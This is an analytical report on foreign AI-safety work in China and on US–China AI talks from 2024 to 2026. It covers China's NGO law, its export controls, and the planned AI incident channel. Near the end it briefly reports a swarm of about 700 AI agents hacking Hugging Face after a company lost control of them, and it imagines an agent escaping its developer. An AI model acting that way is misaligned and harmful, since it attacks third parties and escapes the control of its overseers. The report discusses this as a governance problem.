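A foreign charity needs a permit to hold a meeting about AI safety in mainland China, though diplomats do not. China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017, covers foreign foundations, associations and think tanks active on the mainland. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, administers the law.

Under the law, a foreign charity can work in mainland China in two ways. It can open a representative office once it has found an approved Chinese body to sponsor it and then registered with the police. Or it can run a temporary activity of up to a year through a Chinese partner, such as a public university, which files the plans with the police. A charity that has done neither may not operate on the mainland or fund anyone there to act for it, and Chinese organisations may not take its money.

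The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, is vaguer and probably more frightening. Espionage already included obtaining state secrets and intelligence, and the revision added other documents, data, materials and items that bear on "national security and interests", without defining those interests. The word for security here is again *anquan*. A report on how a Chinese model could help someone attack a power station is plainly about AI safety, but an investigator could also call it a document about national security.

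New export rules may also restrict what Chinese partners can share. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from agents that serve defence or critical information infrastructure. The list is still a draft, but advance registration for some technology transfers began the day it was proposed, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Cheung and Wang report that in July officials had also suggested making leaks of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

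It isn't clear that fear of dangerous AI motivates any of this. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's forum that the early talk of export limits might reflect genuine concern about alignment, or just a growing preoccupation with leaks of know-how. The motive makes little difference to a foreign researcher who wants test results.

### A workshop in Beijing

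Suppose a British charity wants to fund a two-day workshop at a public university in Beijing on testing whether AI models can help people carry out cyberattacks. The charity has no office in China and no reason to open one for a single event, so it needs the university to act as its partner for a temporary activity.

The university must first get any approvals its superiors require, then file with the police at least 15 days before the event. The filing includes the charity's founding documents, a written agreement between the two sides, the workshop's purpose, place and dates, and proof of where the money comes from. The grant goes through the bank account of the university or a registered office, so the charity can't pay the speakers directly.

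This is manageable on paper, but the university decides whether the workshop happens, and it has more to lose than the charity does. An administrator who reads "cyberattacks" and "foreign funding" in the same proposal can turn it down without consequence, or never reply. Official enthusiasm for AI safety may help, because a professor who can quote Xi on human control, or the national framework's sections on loss of control, has a better case to put to a nervous dean.

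A talk on the programme about published tests of a model that anyone can download should be fairly safe. But if an engineer from a Chinese company presents unreleased results about weaknesses in software that runs a power grid, the organisers have to consider espionage law, export rules and the company's own secrets. The Chinese participants carry most of that risk because they live in China. A sensible organiser would leave the talk out, although it may be the one the charity most wanted to hear.

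The charity could look for a university in its own country to organise the workshop instead. The NGO law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between scientific research institutions, to other regulations. But the foreign university would have to be the real organiser, since the law forbids a charity from covertly funding activities. The charity would want a Chinese lawyer's advice before trying this.

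### Routes that remain open

Chinese hosts still invite many foreigners. The World AI Conference in July 2026 had 432 foreign guest speakers, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes a forum there for more than 300 people, some of them from civil society. At such events, the Chinese host handles the permissions, and the speaker brings no grant into the country.

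A conference speech gives little access to anyone's models or data, so smaller meetings are better evidence of the room for foreign engagement. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) records that CnAISDA organised a closed-door dialogue on 18 July about frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, covering evaluation, standards and cooperation. The subject was close to that of the imaginary British workshop. The dialogue took place during the country's biggest AI event, with the right Chinese institutions in charge.

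Joint papers are easier still, because a foreign researcher and a Chinese one can work on public models from their own desks, each paid by their own institution. The charity could also hold its workshop in Singapore and invite Chinese speakers, since the NGO law governs activities on the mainland. The speakers might need their employers' permission to travel and would still have to be careful about what they disclosed.

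Foreign evaluators can do some of the most useful work without a Chinese partner. On 27 July 2026, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3, the numbers that make the model run, so any laboratory with enough computing power can test it for dangerous capabilities. The October draft could limit such testing because it covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. The draft does not cover access through a developer's online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and Concordia AI concluded that the controls would not end the release of open weights.

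## What the US–China government talks show, 2024 to 2026

Official talks are the best available test of the two readings, because each government has to respond to what the other asks for. If the optimists are right, Beijing should attend and accept some practical tasks. If the limits are as narrow as the other camp thinks, it should stick to general principles and keep raising the subject of chips.

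### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The only round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator.

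American officials had told reporters before the talks that they would not negotiate over their technology controls, but the Chinese delegation raised them anyway. In its readout (a government's published summary of a meeting), China said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions and called for the UN to be the main channel for global AI rules. In its own readout, the White House described an exchange of views on AI safety and risk management, and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Both governments called the talks constructive but announced no agreement.

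No second round followed, and neither government has fully explained why. AI was still on the agenda when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing that August, but by then the American election was ten weeks away. In Geneva, technology specialists had led the American delegation and a regional diplomat had led the Chinese one, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting largely as one about relations with America. The Americans had also ruled out discussing the subject China cared about most. After Trump returned to office, his AI Action Plan of July 2025 discussed China's role in international AI governance mainly as an influence to counter, which probably ended whatever remained of the Geneva talks.

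Geneva fits the pessimists' reading fairly well. But Washington also came with a list of things it wouldn't discuss.

### The nuclear statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made that commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it less than two weeks before the Geneva talks.

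So China eventually did something specific that Washington had asked for and got no relief on chips in return. The Biden administration tightened the chip controls again a couple of weeks later. China's timing is also a little surprising, because in July 2024 it had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

The statement required little of either country, though. Neither had announced any wish to let a computer launch its missiles, and neither offered a way to check the other's promise. The wording also doesn't cover AI used to analyse radar data and warn a president of an attack. A human would still decide how to respond, but might have only ten minutes and be relying on a false warning.

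### Beijing, May 2026

The subject came back partly because of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, which Anthropic made available to a limited group of users in the spring of 2026. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated it as hype, or as an excuse to restrict Chinese access, but then began to worry that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, refuse to share them, and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. She thinks this gave Beijing a real incentive to agree on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. In the same forum, Paul Triolo suggests that Washington consider letting China use such models for defence.

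Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. He and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May said that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase China had been promoting. The two governments also agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

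Analysts disagreed about how much this achieved. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and judged that strategic competition was unchanged. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argued that Beijing was trying to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. But Chinese analysts at Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. CSIS and Fudan could both be right, since a government trying to gain time has good reason to welcome a dialogue.

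### New York and Washington, September 2026

By July the two governments were planning AI talks for September. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race. The claim about Washington's motive is guesswork, but the Americans did bring the main proposal.

The talks took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Treasury Secretary Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the US side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang led the Chinese side (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026,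 *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had not been up for negotiation.

Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. The first Chinese summary listed AI-related issues alongside trade and investment but did not mention the American proposal. Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Some press reports shortened this to the first AI dialogue between the two countries, which overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva.

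Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments confirmed an agreement in nearly the same words. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

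This is the strongest evidence in the record for the optimists. China accepted an American safety proposal within a week, with chips still excluded, which was a large change from the Geneva talks.

The two governments disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A month later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed roughly what Kratsios had ruled out, saying that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

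### How to read two accounts of one day

A few hours before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that "super intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic. "I want to leave it exactly where it is", he wrote, and added that this was China's position too. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, quoted in *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump* (Stan, 2026), Xi said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse. According to the same readout, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it.

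The post alone would give the impression that China wanted no safeguards, and the readout alone that Trump had come to accept them.

The post came before the meeting, so it can't be a report of what Xi said there. At best it reflects what Trump had heard about the New York talks. Xi's statement about human control is much better documented, because he also made it in public that day, standing next to Trump, as Roytburg records.

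The words that China attributed to Trump are less certain. The White House had published no readout by the next morning. Its fact sheet, released late on Friday night, confirmed the dialogue, which supports the substance of the part about cooperation. The evidence for the remark about the future of humanity is the Chinese account.

The White House fact sheet has a similar problem. It announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's version of the same agreement, which uses "AI" throughout. Each government's text is reliable mainly for its own position, so the safest material is whatever appears in both.

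In the passages that Stan quotes, Xi proposes no law, no pause and no limit on training. Trump may therefore have been right that China wasn't pressing him for binding restrictions, though he was wrong to suggest that it was content to leave AI alone.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit China hosted in Shenzhen. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and their opening remarks covered Iran, oil shipments, tariffs and American farmers. Two claims about AI came out of the meeting, both from the American side.

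The weaker claim is that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". It comes from an NBC interview with Trump, quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but also that "we didn't get into the definition". By his account, the leaders agreed that guardrails would be good but did not agree on any specific ones. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

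The other claim, Bessent's report of an agreement on military decisions, is more substantial. If he is right, the principle of human involvement now extends well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. But he described the agreement in different ways in a television interview the next day, quoted by AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming drones would break the first rule but not the second. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

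The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments published it. Until China publishes a similar statement about Shenzhen, Bessent's version is best treated as an American account of a conversation.

### Who set the pace

Washington has mostly determined the pace and scope of the talks, at least since 2025. China repeatedly said it was available for talks, and its readout of the Trump–Xi meeting in Busan in October 2025 listed AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation. Little happened until Mythos alarmed both governments. The Americans then chose the topic for the New York talks and excluded chips. Trump and Kratsios have also limited what the dialogue can become by rejecting both strong regulation and global rules.

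In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, legal scholar Gilad Abiri also places the obstacle in Washington. He argues that an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He thinks an idea that has become American policy stands in the way.

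Nobody has tested how China would respond to an American offer of, say, mutual inspections, so we can't conclude that Beijing is ready for anything Washington might offer. Calling for global rules is easy while the US refuses to consider them. In 2024, when the Biden administration was more interested in AI safety, China used its one meeting to complain about restrictions. By the New York talks, China was willing to go ahead even though the Americans would not discuss chips. Fear of American hacking tools probably explains this change better than the official texts on safety, which used similar language in both years.

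### What it means that trade negotiators host the talks

He Lifeng, a vice premier who leads for China on economic relations with the United States, far outranks the diplomat who went to Geneva. His team also meets the Americans often. The September session was the eighth round of trade consultations, so the two governments could discuss AI there without setting up a new forum. This helped considerably, because they had not met on the subject for two years.

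None of the four people who led the New York talks works mainly on AI. China's internet regulator and the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs would know most about China's side of an incident, but neither helped lead the talks. Specialists may still have joined the working-level meetings that continued on Monday.

A trade dispute could also disrupt the AI dialogue. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi may have to settle its future when they meet in Miami in mid-December. If they fail, trade will be more urgent for He and Bessent than incident reports. Trade negotiators also seek something in return for each concession. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so the Chinese team has an obvious reason to link the AI dialogue to trade later, despite what Greer says about keeping them separate.

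George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the talks would become substantive only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks a warning channel can work without that trust. The trade setting suits Chen's view better, because trade negotiators can build trust through small deals on soybeans, while a warning channel needs technical staff available by phone.

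### What is in operation

Very little, as far as anyone outside the two governments can tell.

| Commitment | Who reported it | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | Both governments | No public means of checking it |
| Regular AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments | One session, in New York, before the leaders' agreement |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments | Still being set up in November |
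| Humans involved in major military action (November 2026) | Bessent | No explanation of how it would work |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump | No definition |

It isn't clear that the November session of the dialogue took place. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said that the United States had begun a new round of AI dialogue and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). But six days later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming, and so did Caixin on 24 November. Neither government appears to have announced a session since then. Officials may have met quietly, or counted the AI discussions in Shenzhen as the session.

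The AI channel compares poorly with the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed to in May and which first met, by video, on 13 November. The AI channel is newer, so a delay of two months proves nothing yet. But the two governments haven't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

They don't define an incident either. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers, including Chinese ones, share open models. Without a definition, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing. The attack was serious and an American company had lost control of its own system, but a government would prefer to call such an embarrassing incident a private matter.

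Earlier hotlines give some reason to doubt that the two governments would use a notification mechanism. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, though both times the two countries had ways to get in touch. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the mechanism is well within reach but questions whether the governments would use it effectively.

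He also points out that companies have no part in it. Nikkei reported before the New York talks that the Americans intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but the September agreement, as published, includes no such arrangement. This matters because a developer will often be the first to know that one of its agents has escaped, and an engineer at DeepSeek or Anthropic who found out would have to convince their own government to pass on the warning.
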